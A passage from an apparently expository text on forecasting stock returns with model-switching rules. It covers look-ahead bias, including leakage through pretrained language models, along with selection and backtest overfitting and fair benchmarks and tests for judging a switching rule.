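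The drop from 16.78% to −4.33% reflects estimation noise as well as the loss of hindsight. The annual version of the regression also includes changes in wealth and income from nearby years, which brings it to thirteen coefficients. Welch and Goyal had only about twenty years of data to estimate them when the forecasts began, so the early values of the second version must have been very noisy. A forecaster at the time would have faced the same noise, so the second column shows how well she could have expected to do. The five-year forecasts suggest that *cay* may still contain useful information, although Welch and Goyal hesitate to endorse it on so few independent observations.

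Lettau and Ludvigson made this choice because they assumed that households know more about the relation between consumption and wealth than an economist can estimate from a short sample. That assumption is reasonable in a study of whether expected returns vary over time, but it doesn't help someone who has to issue a forecast without the households' knowledge.

A researcher makes the same mistake on a smaller scale when she prepares all the data before the backtest starts. For example, she might standardize each predictor using its full-sample mean and standard deviation. This doesn't change the forecasts from an ordinary regression with a constant, because the fitted coefficients adjust. It does affect methods that shrink coefficients toward zero, and any rule of the form "use this model when the predictor is unusually high", because what counts as unusual then depends on later values. Factors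 extracted from many series and cut-offs for extreme observations carry the same risk when they are estimated on the full sample.

To check whether a predictor contains future information, the forecaster can build it twice, once with data to 1990 and once with data to 2005, and compare the values for 1970. If they differ, the 1970 value in the second version depends on data from after 1990.

### Smoothing that reaches past the decision date

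Future information can also leak into the choice between candidates, even when none of their forecasts uses it. This happened in *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2023), a prominent study of a rule very close to the switching rule. The paper argued that US stock returns are unpredictable most of the time but become predictable during short periods, called pockets.

Their method has two steps. First they regress the market's daily excess return on a predictor, such as the Treasury bill rate, giving more weight to recent days. Then they compute the loss difference between the prevailing mean $\bar r_t$ and this regression's forecast $\hat r_t$:

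$$\mathrm{SED}_t = (r_t - \bar r_t)^2 - (r_t - \hat r_t)^2$$

The difference is positive on days when the regression's forecast was closer to the actual return than the prevailing mean was. It varies a lot from day to day, so the method smooths it. If the smoothed value is above zero, the day belongs to a pocket, and an investor who follows the method uses the regression. Otherwise she uses the prevailing mean. In effect, the method switches between two models based on their recent errors, giving gradually less weight to older ones.

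The smoothing uses a kernel, which is a set of weights that decline with distance from a given date. A one-sided kernel gives weight only to earlier days, while a two-sided kernel also gives weight to later ones. The article described a one-sided kernel, but Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication*, found a two-sided one in the code.

In the six-month worked run, the rule with a trailing three-month window picked model B for months 4 and 5, and the squared errors added up to 29. With a centered window, the choice for month 4 depends on the errors of months 3, 4 and 5, and the choice for month 5 on those of months 4, 5 and 6. The rule then picks model A both times, and the sum falls to 20.5. Each model's forecasts are the same in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from using errors that would not have been known when the model was chosen.

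Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann acknowledge the error in their 2024 *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* and explain how it arose. An early version of the project had used two-sided kernels. When they compiled the program's main routines to make it run faster, they compiled the old routine under a name that suggested it was one-sided, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the article.

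Cakici and colleagues, who replicated the study, conclude that correcting the leak invalidates most of Farmer and colleagues' findings, and that pockets, if they exist, are of little help in forecasting the market. Farmer and colleagues reply that their regression forecasts used only past data and that the leak affected only the identification of pockets. In their view, the pockets may be real even if no one could have identified them in time. They compare pockets to recessions, when returns also seem to be more predictable, although nobody knows a recession's dates until months later.

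The comparison between pockets and recessions is weaker than it sounds, and Farmer and colleagues warn against taking it too far. Economists date recessions from output and employment, but the dates of the two-sided pockets come partly from the returns that the regression is supposed to predict. Even in pure noise, a useless regression will do well in some stretches by chance, and a two-sided kernel will mark those stretches as pockets. The dispute matters less to a forecaster, since both sides agree that she couldn't have followed the original procedure in real time.

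With the one-sided kernel, many more pockets appear, some lasting a single period, and the gains become much weaker or vanish. To address this, Farmer and colleagues propose shrinking the regression's forecasts toward zero before looking for pockets, capping extreme forecasts using only past data, and ignoring pockets shorter than 21 trading days. With these changes, investors using any one of four predictors would have had Sharpe ratios between 0.48 and 0.71, compared with 0.46 using the prevailing mean.

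The repaired version no longer uses future returns, but its designers chose the repair after seeing the corrected original fail, and its success depends on the details. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, ran 19,440 variants of the repaired method, and most did not beat the prevailing mean at the usual significance level. Messore (2025), in the master's thesis *Daily Returns Predictability*, reran all three versions on data up to 2024. The two-sided kernel again produced long, strong pockets. The one-sided kernel brought performance closer to the prevailing mean's, and scaling down the forecasts recovered part of the loss.

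### Candidates that later research discovered

Even if a forecaster dates every number correctly, her list of candidates can still reflect future information. Companies that expand their assets quickly tend to have low stock returns afterwards, which finance researchers know mainly from a 2008 article. Including asset growth as a predictor in a backtest that starts in 1987 means assuming that an investor at the time would have thought of it and chosen it over thousands of other accounting figures that turned out to be useless.

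Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated the effect of this assumption. They applied 76 standard transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 items from company accounts. After removing redundant combinations, they had 18,113 signals. An investor could have built the same list without knowing what later research would find.

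They then trained boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, to predict each stock's return over the next year. They first trained the model on data from 1963 to 1974, chose its settings using 1975 to 1986, and evaluated it from 1987 to 2019, refitting it every year. Every July, the simulated investor bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest. Because accounts are published with a delay, the investor used only those from the previous calendar year.

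Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also ran their methods on previously published predictors. The results below come from the final version of their study, *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*. All results are before trading costs, and the returns are for equally weighted stock portfolios.

| Inputs and method | Return per month | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18,113 accounting signals, boosted trees | 0.95% | 1.02 |
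| Published predictors from one large public collection, boosted trees | 5.14% | 3.64 |
| 18,113 accounting signals, ranking by past performance | not reported here | 1.60 |

With portfolios that weight stocks by market value, the boosted trees on accounting signals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the stock market as a whole over the same years.

Hindsight may explain some or all of the difference between 3.64 and 1.02, and the 2023 version of the study comes close to attributing all of it to hindsight. Bad programming isn't the cause, because the trees work very well on published predictors. Last month's return, which the published collections include and the accounting signals lack, explains little of the difference either. Removing it in the 2023 version only reduced the monthly return from 5.18% to 4.87%.

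The last row of the table fits the hindsight explanation less well. The investor tests each of the 18,113 signals separately, ranks them every year by how reliably they have made money so far, and combines the best tenth while betting against the worst. This simple procedure did much better than the trees on the same inputs, so the long list contained information that the trees failed to extract. The 2025 version therefore emphasizes feature engineering more, meaning the human work of choosing and shaping the inputs. Economists who pick predictors for good reasons may help a model in a way that an investor in 1987 could have partly imitated. The study can't show how much of the difference comes from this kind of skill and how much comes from hindsight.

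An investor in 1987 had no way to know which predictors would later be published, even though most of those predictors were probably not pure luck. Li and colleagues cite estimates by the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff that returns to published predictors were 26% lower after the end of the original sample and 58% lower after publication. Much of the original return therefore survived until publication.

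A backtest can also use future information by applying forecasting methods that weren't yet available. Li and colleagues note that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may not have had the algorithms or computing power to run the strategy, so even the Sharpe ratio of 1.02 may be too high.

The simplest safeguard for a switching rule is to give every candidate an entry date before which the rule can't choose it. Asset growth, for example, would enter in 2008. But a candidate's error record from before its entry date looks too good, because researchers noticed the candidate for having worked in those years. A cautious forecaster therefore starts the record at publication and doesn't let the rule choose the candidate until the record fills a selection window.

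### Pretrained models

A large language model can bring future information into the selection because its training text usually runs up to a year or so before its release. If a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2023 whether a headline from 2015 is good or bad for a company, the answer may reflect what happened to the company next. Models pretrained on large collections of numerical series raise the same problem. Even if the collection leaves out the US stock market, it may contain other countries' markets for the same months, which tend to rise and fall with the US market.

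Telling a language model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent look-ahead bias. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which the bias could persist despite such instructions. Researchers have also tried masking, which removes names and other details that would let the model recognize the case. Masking reduces the leak but may also remove meaning that the model needs.

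*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way to measure the problem using Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose training data end in December 2023. For each case, it estimates how likely it is that the model had already learned the relevant facts in training. The model's answers should predict returns better where this likelihood is high if they draw on those facts, and equally well whether it is high or low if they draw only on the headline.

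Within the training period, a one-step improvement in the model's verdict was associated with a 0.21% higher next-day return. The link between memory and accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended. A second test, on companies' investment spending, had the same pattern, with a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of prior knowledge strengthening the model's predictive effect by about 12%. The researchers conclude that memory accounts for a nontrivial share of the apparent accuracy, though they don't recommend discarding such forecasts. The evidence from investment spending is only just significant, and with only one year of later data, a small effect in 2024 would be hard to detect. Still, the link disappeared after the training data ended, as one would expect if it came from memory.

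A more direct approach is to train each language model only on text available up to a given date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two families of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. When the researchers used financial news to pick stocks, models with early and late cut-offs performed about equally well. They found this "somewhat surprising" and judged the look-ahead bias to be modest.

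*DatedGPT* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used several models to classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's stock. For the paper's own dated model, a one-standard-deviation rise in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.295 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.261 for Gemma-3-4B-it, neither of which has a dated cut-off. The dated model is less than half the size of either, which if anything puts it at a disadvantage.

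These results do not show that language models avoid using future information in every kind of forecast. A headline about a company's profits usually makes clear whether the news is good or bad, and few people write about how one stock moved the next day. Future information is more likely to affect forecasts of the whole market. Recent text contains many accounts of the October 2008 stock crash, so a researcher who asks a model trained on it for a forecast as of September 2008 should expect those accounts to affect the answer.

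Training a model only on text up to a certain date also limits its performance, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. The paper presents a version of ChronoGPT trained only on text up to 1999, and suggests comparing such a model with one of similar size that has no date restriction. A performance gap between the two could reflect hindsight, but it could also reflect better or more plentiful training text. Another option is to compare models with different training cut-offs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) does this with GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o, over the period after GPT-3.5's training data end. The same study also prompts the model to recall past currency returns, builds a portfolio from the answers and uses it as a benchmark. Forecasts that earn no more than this portfolio may reflect only memorized returns.

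Errors from before a model's training cut-off can contaminate a switching rule's selection after that date, because they remain in the selection window. If the training data end in December 2023 and the window is 36 months, most of the errors in the window in early 2025 still come from months the training data may cover. The rule may therefore favor the model even though its new forecasts don't benefit from future information. The window doesn't exclude all of those months until the end of December 2026. Until then, the forecaster should leave the model out or replace its earlier errors with those of dated versions, each with training data that end no later than the forecast date. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) uses such versions.

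### A procedure for finding leaks

Three checks, in this order, find most of these problems.

1. **Date-stamp every input.** Record when each figure became public, as well as the period it describes. Do the same for each error, using the date of the last return it covers. Give every candidate an entry date, and every pretrained model the date on which its training data end. Then have the program refuse any item whose date is later than the decision.

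2. **Cut the data off at $t$ and rerun.** Choose a past decision date, delete everything after it, and run the whole program again, including the steps that build the predictors and smooth the errors. The forecast and the chosen candidate should match the saved ones exactly, provided that any random numbers start from the same seed. Repeat this for a few dates across the sample. A single run of this kind could have exposed the two-sided kernel, and it also catches full-sample coefficients and errors that enter the record too early. It doesn't catch revised figures, because they sit in rows before $t$, and it can't remove what a pretrained model has already learned. Those depend on the date stamps.

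3. **Delay every input by one period.** If the switching rule used January's data for its February forecast, make it use December's, and see whether the gain over the benchmark vanishes. A slow-moving predictor such as the dividend–price ratio hardly changes in a month, so most of a real gain should survive. If it doesn't, delay the inputs one at a time to find the one responsible, and look up when it was really available. With fast signals the result is ambiguous, since news from last month may be worthless today for perfectly good reasons.

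## How reliably a trailing error record identifies the better model

Even when every figure is dated correctly, the candidate model with the lowest trailing MSE may rank first by luck. A simple case shows how often this happens. Nothing in this case changes over time and no future information leaks in, so only chance can mislead the forecaster.

### A useful model against the known mean

Suppose monthly returns have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly. One candidate always forecasts $\mu$. The other, a useful model, forecasts $\mu + s_t$, where the signal $s_t$ varies around zero with variance $0.01\sigma^2$. The return is

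$$r_t = \mu + s_t + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is unpredictable and has variance $0.99\sigma^2$. Both $s_t$ and $e_t$ are normally distributed, independent of each other and independent from month to month. Forecasting the mean has an MSE of $\sigma^2$ and the useful model has one of $0.99\sigma^2$, so its true R² is 1%. That is about twice what a good monthly predictor achieves in practice.

The loss difference in one month is the squared error of the mean minus that of the useful model:

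$$d_t = (s_t + e_t)^2 - e_t^2 = s_t^2 + 2 s_t e_t$$

The product $s_t e_t$ averages zero, so the mean of $d_t$ is the variance of the signal, $0.01\sigma^2$. The variance of $s_t^2$ is $2 \times 0.01^2\sigma^4 = 0.0002\sigma^4$, and the variance of $2s_te_t$ is $4 \times 0.01 \times 0.99\sigma^4 = 0.0396\sigma^4$. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of $d_t$ is $0.0398\sigma^4$ and its standard deviation is $0.1995\sigma^2$. With a typical error of five points, the useful model gains an average of 0.25 squared points a month, with a standard deviation of about 5.

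The ratio of mean to standard deviation is $0.01/0.1995$, or 0.05 a month. Averaging over $m$ months divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$, and the average of many months is close to normal. The useful model therefore has the lower trailing MSE with probability $\Phi(0.05\sqrt m)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For 60 months, that is $\Phi(0.39)$, or 65%.

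With a true R² of 0.5%, the mean of $d_t$ is $0.005\sigma^2$ and its variance is $(0.00005 + 0.0199)\sigma^4 = 0.01995\sigma^4$. The standard deviation is $0.141\sigma^2$, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.035.

| Selection window | Useful model leads, true R² 1% | Useful model leads, true R² 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 62% | 58% |
| 60 months | 65% | 61% |
| 120 months | 71% | 65% |
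| 360 months | 83% | 75% |
| Window needed for 95% | 90 years | 180 years |

For 95%, the average must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which takes $(1.645/0.0501)^2$ or about 1,080 months. The ratio is roughly half the square root of R², so halving R² doubles the number of months required. The 180 years in the last column is longer than the US return record that Campbell and Thompson used, which starts in 1871.

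Choosing between two useful models is harder still, because the noise in the comparison depends on how far apart their forecasts are. Suppose one model has a true R² of 1%, another has 0.5%, and they use unrelated signals. The better model's expected squared error is lower by only $0.005\sigma^2$ a month. The gap between the forecasts has a variance of $0.015\sigma^2$, so the monthly loss difference has a standard deviation of $0.244\sigma^2$. After 60 months the better model has the lower average error 56% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take more than 500 years of data.

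### The best of twenty worthless forecasts

A longer list of candidates creates a different problem, because one of them will almost certainly have been lucky. Suppose the forecaster has twenty worthless models. Each forecasts $\mu$ plus noise, where the noise is normal with variance $0.01\sigma^2$ and has nothing to do with returns or with the other models. If $n_t$ is one model's noise, its loss difference against the known mean is

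$$(r_t-\mu)^2 - (r_t-\mu-n_t)^2 = 2n_t(r_t-\mu) - n_t^2$$

The benchmark's squared error minus the model's averages $-0.01\sigma^2$ per month, so each model's true R² is −1%. The monthly difference has a variance of $0.04\sigma^4 + 0.0002\sigma^4 = 0.0402\sigma^4$ and a standard deviation of $0.2005\sigma^2$. Measured over 60 months, a model's R² therefore has a standard deviation of $0.2005/\sqrt{60}$, or 2.6 percentage points.

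The forecaster looks only at the highest of the twenty scores. The largest of $N$ independent standard normal draws falls below $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^N$. For twenty draws, the average of the largest works out at 1.87. The best of the twenty models thus has an expected measured R² of

$$-1\% + 1.87 \times 2.59\% \approx 3.8\%$$

The winning model's true R² is still −1%. Because the model has no forecasting skill, the 4.8-point gap between its measured and true R² is entirely due to selection overfitting.

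Including the mean among the candidates is good practice but hardly helps here. A single worthless model has a 65% chance of trailing the mean over 60 months, but the chance that all twenty trail it is $0.65^{20}$, about two in ten thousand, so the switching rule would almost always pick one of the worthless models.

The rule still needs a window of about thirty years to break even with the known mean when the useful model, with a true R² of 1%, is added to the twenty. Assuming the scores are independent and normal, the useful model has the lowest trailing MSE 17% of the time with a 60-month window, 25% with 120 months and 51% with 360 months. The rule's true R² is 1% when it picks the useful model and −1% when it picks any other, so it averages about −0.7% with the 60-month window.

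### Number of candidates, window length and correlation

For large $N$, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation to the expected maximum:

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. For twenty draws the formula gives 1.90, slightly above the exact 1.87. The expected maximum stays below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so it grows slowly. The table uses exact values of the expected maximum to show the measured R² of the best model among worthless ones like the twenty above.

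| Worthless candidates | 60 months | 120 months | 360 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

Over 60 months, going from one candidate to twenty adds 4.8 points of bias, while going from twenty to a thousand adds only 3.6. The bias shrinks with the square root of the window's length, so halving it takes four times as much data. Even after thirty years, the best of twenty worthless models looks on average as good as a model with a true R² of 1%.

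Real candidates are rarely independent, and correlation reduces the bias. If every pair of forecasts has correlation $\rho$, their loss differences have nearly the same correlation. Each model's score is then the sum of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, and only its own part can put it ahead of the others. The expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With twenty candidates and 60 months, the best measured R² falls from 3.8% to 2.4% if the correlation is 0.5, and to 0.5% if it is 0.9. The common part remains, so in a lucky stretch all twenty may beat the mean together, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation.

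Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated a search among trading strategies on unpredictable returns and measured each strategy by the absolute value of its test statistic. With 500 independent strategies, the largest value averaged 3.26. When the 500 strategies fell into ten groups of near copies, it averaged 1.90, the same as with ten independent strategies.

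Nikolopoulos converts a correlated list into an equivalent number of independent strategies by dividing the square of the number of candidates by the sum of all the squared entries in their correlation matrix. The formula worked well for groups of near copies, but it isn't meant for every pattern of correlation. For twenty candidates that all have correlation 0.5, it gives 3.5 independent candidates, which would have an expected maximum a little under 1. The true value is $1.87\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.32, which corresponds to between six and seven independent candidates, so a forecaster who relied on the formula here would underestimate the role of luck.

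### Estimation error, fat tails and crash months

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the useful model's slope, but in practice she has to estimate it. If the true R² is 1% and the estimation window is 120 months, estimation noise adds about 1/120 of the variance, or 0.83%, to the average squared error, leaving an average gain of 0.17%. If she fits the slope once on 120 months and keeps it through a 60-month selection window, the regression beats the known mean over that window about 55% of the time, compared with 65% if she knew the slope.

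A bad record is weak evidence that a predictor is useless. Hjalmarsson (2006), in *Should We Expect Significant Out-of-Sample Results When Predicting Stock Returns?*, found by simulation that typical out-of-sample exercises are unlikely to produce any evidence of predictability, even when returns are predictable and the forecaster estimates the correct model.

Fat tails, meaning more very large returns than a normal distribution would produce, have little effect on a comparison of two models if the size of the signal is unrelated to the size of the surprise. The variance of $2s_te_t$ is then four times the product of the variances of the signal and the surprise, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the ratio of 0.05 hardly changes. But many predictors, such as interest-rate spreads, move furthest from their averages in turbulent markets, when surprises are also largest. The loss difference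 is then noisier than the formula implies, and the useful model leads less often.

Nikolopoulos warns that the normal approximation may understate how much luck raises the best score when returns have fat tails and the number of strategies is large relative to the sample size. In simulations with one common fat-tailed distribution, however, the approximation remained accurate for the sample sizes and numbers of strategies tested.

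A single crash can outweigh years of ordinary months in a trailing error record. Suppose the mean return is known to be 0.5%, the typical forecast error is five points, and a useful model happens to forecast 1% in a month when the market falls 20%. The squared error is 441 for the model and 420.25 for the mean, and the difference of 20.75 cancels 83 months of the model's average gain of 0.25. If the model had forecast 0% that month, it would have gained 20.25 instead, though both forecasts are half a point from the mean, which is ordinary for this model.

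In a longer list of candidates, a crash most improves the trailing record of whichever model had the lowest forecast that month. Among the twenty worthless models, the lowest forecast in any month is on average about 0.93 points below the mean. In the crash month, a gap of that size cuts the model's 60-month trailing MSE by 0.62 relative to the mean's, more than twice the useful model's true edge. Timmermann warns more generally that methods that adapt quickly are sensitive to outliers. Recomputing the ranking without the month that affects it most shows whether the choice of model depends on that one observation.

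### A wrong pick and a wrong record

Choosing the worse model and trusting the winner's record are separate mistakes with different consequences. With two candidates, wrong picks raise the average MSE by the difference between the models' true MSEs times the probability of choosing the worse one. For the useful model and the known mean with a 60-month window, the increase is 1% of the variance times 35%, or 0.35% of the variance. If the typical error is five points, this raises the RMSE by less than 0.01 points.

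The loss is even smaller when the candidates are nearly equal. With a true R² of only 0.1%, the rule picks the wrong model 45% of the time, close to a coin toss, but loses just 0.045% of the variance on average. Although these losses are small relative to total forecast error, the rule that loses 0.35% gives up a third of the available gain.

Believing the winner's record usually does more harm than picking the winner. With the twenty worthless models, a forecaster who picks the winner loses 1% of the variance relative to the mean. If she also believes the winner's recorded R² of 3.8%, she overestimates its true R² by 4.8 points. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, a genuine monthly R² of 3.8% would multiply an investor's average excess return by about 4.5. Someone expecting that might borrow to invest, pay high trading costs or give up a sound alternative.

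Research on machine learning shows both mistakes outside finance. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied programs that learn to sort cases into two classes. Researchers usually choose the settings of such programs by cross-validation, which means fitting the program repeatedly on part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. In one experiment, Cawley and Talbot generated a thousand artificial samples of 64 cases each and tuned the settings step by step. The cross-validation error kept falling on average, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps because the tuning was then fitting chance features of each sample.

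They trace the problem to the variance of the criterion. An unbiased estimate of error that varies a lot from sample to sample can be a worse guide for choosing a model than a biased but steadier one. When they chose settings on separate validation sets, the choices made with 256 cases clustered much more tightly around the best values than those made with 64. The trailing MSE has the same defect. It is a fair estimate of each fixed candidate's error, but its noise is large compared with the differences between candidates.

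Cawley and Talbot also compared a simple method with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input. The simple method is a special case of the flexible one, so the flexible version would do at least as well if both had ideal settings. On real data, the simple method had significantly lower error on seven of thirteen problems, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one. On heart disease data, the flexible version had the better selection score but an error rate of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple method.

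One study measured the bias in the winning model's record by choosing settings once on all the data and then cross-validating the result. This understated the error on all thirteen problems. On breast-cancer data, the reported error was 26.3%, compared with 27.5% when the settings were chosen again within each round of cross-validation. Three rival algorithms differed by about 0.2 points on that problem under a fair comparison, so the bias was several times larger than the difference between the algorithms.

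Wainer and Cawley (2021), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested whether biased scores lead to worse choices, using 12 algorithms and 115 real data sets. They compared choosing an algorithm directly from the biased scores with choosing by nested cross-validation, which removes the bias by repeating the tuning inside every round but takes much more computation. The two procedures led to the same choice 62% of the time, or 71% when the choice was among three strong algorithms. When the choices differed, the loss of accuracy on new data was typically smaller than the ordinary error in estimating accuracy.

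The biased scores did little harm to the ranking there because the algorithms had only one to three settings each, so the bias was similar for all of them. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings. Return-forecasting models can easily differ in this way. If a forecaster tunes a neural network on the months in the selection window, its record there will look better than it should, an advantage the prevailing mean lacks because it has no settings to tune. She should therefore choose each model's settings using data that predate every forecast in its record.

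Their result also doesn't make the scores credible estimates of accuracy. They limit it to practitioners who only need a good algorithm and exclude researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another.

### Backtest overfitting

Selection overfitting can also happen when a researcher tries several versions of a whole procedure on historical data and reports the best. Finance researchers call this backtest overfitting. It can affect a switching rule even if the rule never uses future information. A researcher who tries five selection windows, four lists of candidates and three refitting schedules has sixty versions to choose from.

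Bailey and colleagues show how few trials can make a worthless strategy look good. They consider strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero and independent, normally distributed returns, so the annual Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt y$. With one year of data, the best of ten such strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57 by their approximation, or 1.54 exactly. With five years of data, they advise trying no more than 45 independent versions, because the expected best Sharpe ratio then reaches 1. Their warning about unreported trials holds, but they overstate it by calling such a result almost guaranteed beyond 45 trials. Under their own assumptions, the chance that at least one of 45 worthless strategies exceeds 1 is about 44%.

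Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, tested the danger on actual stock returns. They took predictors from three earlier studies and made out-of-sample forecasts with every combination of them, using several estimation windows. For one data set, with monthly US returns and nine predictors, this gave 1,533 versions. A dollar invested according to the best version grew to $84.25 between 1964 and 1992, compared with $17.55 for holding the market. When the same predictors were used with a five-year estimation window instead of an expanding one, the dollar grew to only $22.02.

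Cooper and Gulen then replaced the predictors with random numbers and repeated the search. In a data set with quarterly US returns and 508 versions, the best random model after a single search reached between 56% and 93% of the best real model's performance, depending on the measure. After ten searches, it matched or exceeded the real model on all five measures. In the monthly data, the random models reached only between 65% and 96% after fifteen searches, so some of the real predictability there may not come from luck. The comparison shows that out-of-sample forecasts give no protection against lucky results if the researcher picks the best of many out-of-sample records, though they acknowledge that it can't prove any particular predictor is useless.

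The number of trials depends on what the researcher was free to select. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of AI trading programs, gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A researcher who ranks the combinations by their five-run averages is choosing among 12 options, while one who keeps the best single run is choosing among as many as 60. The count should also include failed versions and changes made after looking at returns. However, similar versions are not independent trials, so the raw count overstates how much the best result could owe to luck.

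The usual safeguard is to reserve the last part of the data, called the hold-out, for a final check. The check works if the researcher runs it only once. In Nikolopoulos's simulations with 1,000 worthless strategies, the winner's test statistic averaged 3.48 in the data used for selection and 0.80 in later data, the same as for a strategy picked at random. But if a researcher revises the rule after a disappointing check, the hold-out becomes part of the selection data.

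Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, consider hold-outs unreliable for investment backtests and propose a method that reuses the whole record. It divides the record into blocks, finds the best strategy on half of them and ranks that strategy on the other half, then repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median on the other half. It should be about 50% for twenty equally worthless models. The method measures how much luck affects a ranking, but not what a forecaster would have earned in real time, because many of the splits use later data to choose a strategy and earlier data to test it.

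A forecaster can also correct the winner's score by subtracting the expected maximum from it. This gives the right answer on average when all the candidates are equally good. In the twenty-model example, subtracting 4.8 points from 3.8% gives −1%. If some candidates are better than others, luck probably accounts for less of the winner's score, so the correction is too large.

Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared this correction with several others in simulations of up to 1,000 strategies and two to eight years of daily returns. James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls the best score toward the average of all the scores, did best across many realistic settings. The fraction of the winner's lead that it keeps is

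$$1 - \frac{(N-2)\,v}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}$$

or zero if this is negative, where $x_j$ is candidate $j$'s score, $\bar x$ is the average score and $v$ is the variance of the noise in one score. If the twenty worthless models' scores are as spread out as noise alone would make them, the sum is about $19v$ and the forecaster keeps one nineteenth of the lead. Her estimate of the winner's R² falls from 3.8% to about −0.7%. If the variance of the scores is twice what noise would produce, she keeps about half.

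Pav studied Sharpe ratios, but the same arithmetic applies to any scores with roughly normal noise of equal size. Shrinkage did somewhat worse than subtracting the expected maximum when the strategies were of only two kinds, good and bad, and the simulations covered only a handful of settings. Shrinkage pulls every score toward the same average by the same fraction, so it corrects the forecaster's estimate of how good the winner is but doesn't change which model she picks. Formal tests that allow for the number of candidates address a separate question, whether any of them beats the benchmark. If the models' relative accuracy also drifts over time, even the very long windows in these calculations would not identify the model that is best now.

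## Testing whether switching beat a fixed choice

When a model is selected for its low past error, that record overstates its accuracy. A fair test of a switching rule therefore uses only the forecasts the rule issued during the evaluation period and compares them with several rival forecasts for the same months. A positive out-of-sample R² against the prevailing mean suggests that the forecasts contained some information, but not that switching was a good way to use it.

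### What to compare the rule with

The constructed results below are for a rule that chooses among twelve candidates.

| Forecast | MSE | R² against the prevailing mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing mean | 25.00 | 0 |
| Switching rule | 24.90 | 0.4% |
| Candidate that looked best at the start, kept throughout | 24.85 | 0.6% |
| Equal-weighted average of all twelve | 24.80 | 0.8% |
| Best candidate in hindsight, kept throughout | 24.75 | 1.0% |
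| Worst candidate in hindsight, kept throughout | 25.40 | −1.6% |

This rule beat the prevailing mean with an R² of 0.4%, which is a good monthly value. But the forecaster would have done better to choose one model and keep it, and better still to average all the forecasts.

Each benchmark rules out a different mistake. Without the prevailing mean, a rule that merely beats some bad regressions can pass for evidence that returns are predictable. Without the individual candidates, a reader can't tell whether the rule gained from switching or from using one good candidate most of the time. The candidate that looked best at the start shows what a single selection would have achieved. If it is left out, the later switches may get credit for a gain that the first choice alone would have produced. Without the equal-weighted average, a gain that came from having twelve models may be mistaken for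 an ability to choose among them.

The model that did best in hindsight shows the most a fixed choice could have gained. Without this comparison, a reader may conclude that none of the models worked, when in fact one did and the switching rule failed to pick it. It is unfair as the only benchmark, because nobody could have known at the start which model would do best.

A switching rule can in principle beat the best fixed candidate by using different models at different times. Its error can't be lower than that from using the closest forecast every month. In the six-month worked run, that minimum was 21.50, compared with 22.75 for the better model and 31.25 for the rule. The gap between the rule's error and this minimum is a poor guide to how much a better rule could gain. For example, if the only candidates were the known mean and a model with a true R² of 1%, picking the closer forecast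 each month in hindsight would give an R² of about 7%.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a rule that beats every rival may have been lucky. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995, and *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) describes it as by far the most popular test of forecast accuracy. Let $d_t$ be the squared error of the fixed choice minus that of the switching rule, so that positive values favor the rule. If $\bar d$ is the average over $n$ months, the statistic is

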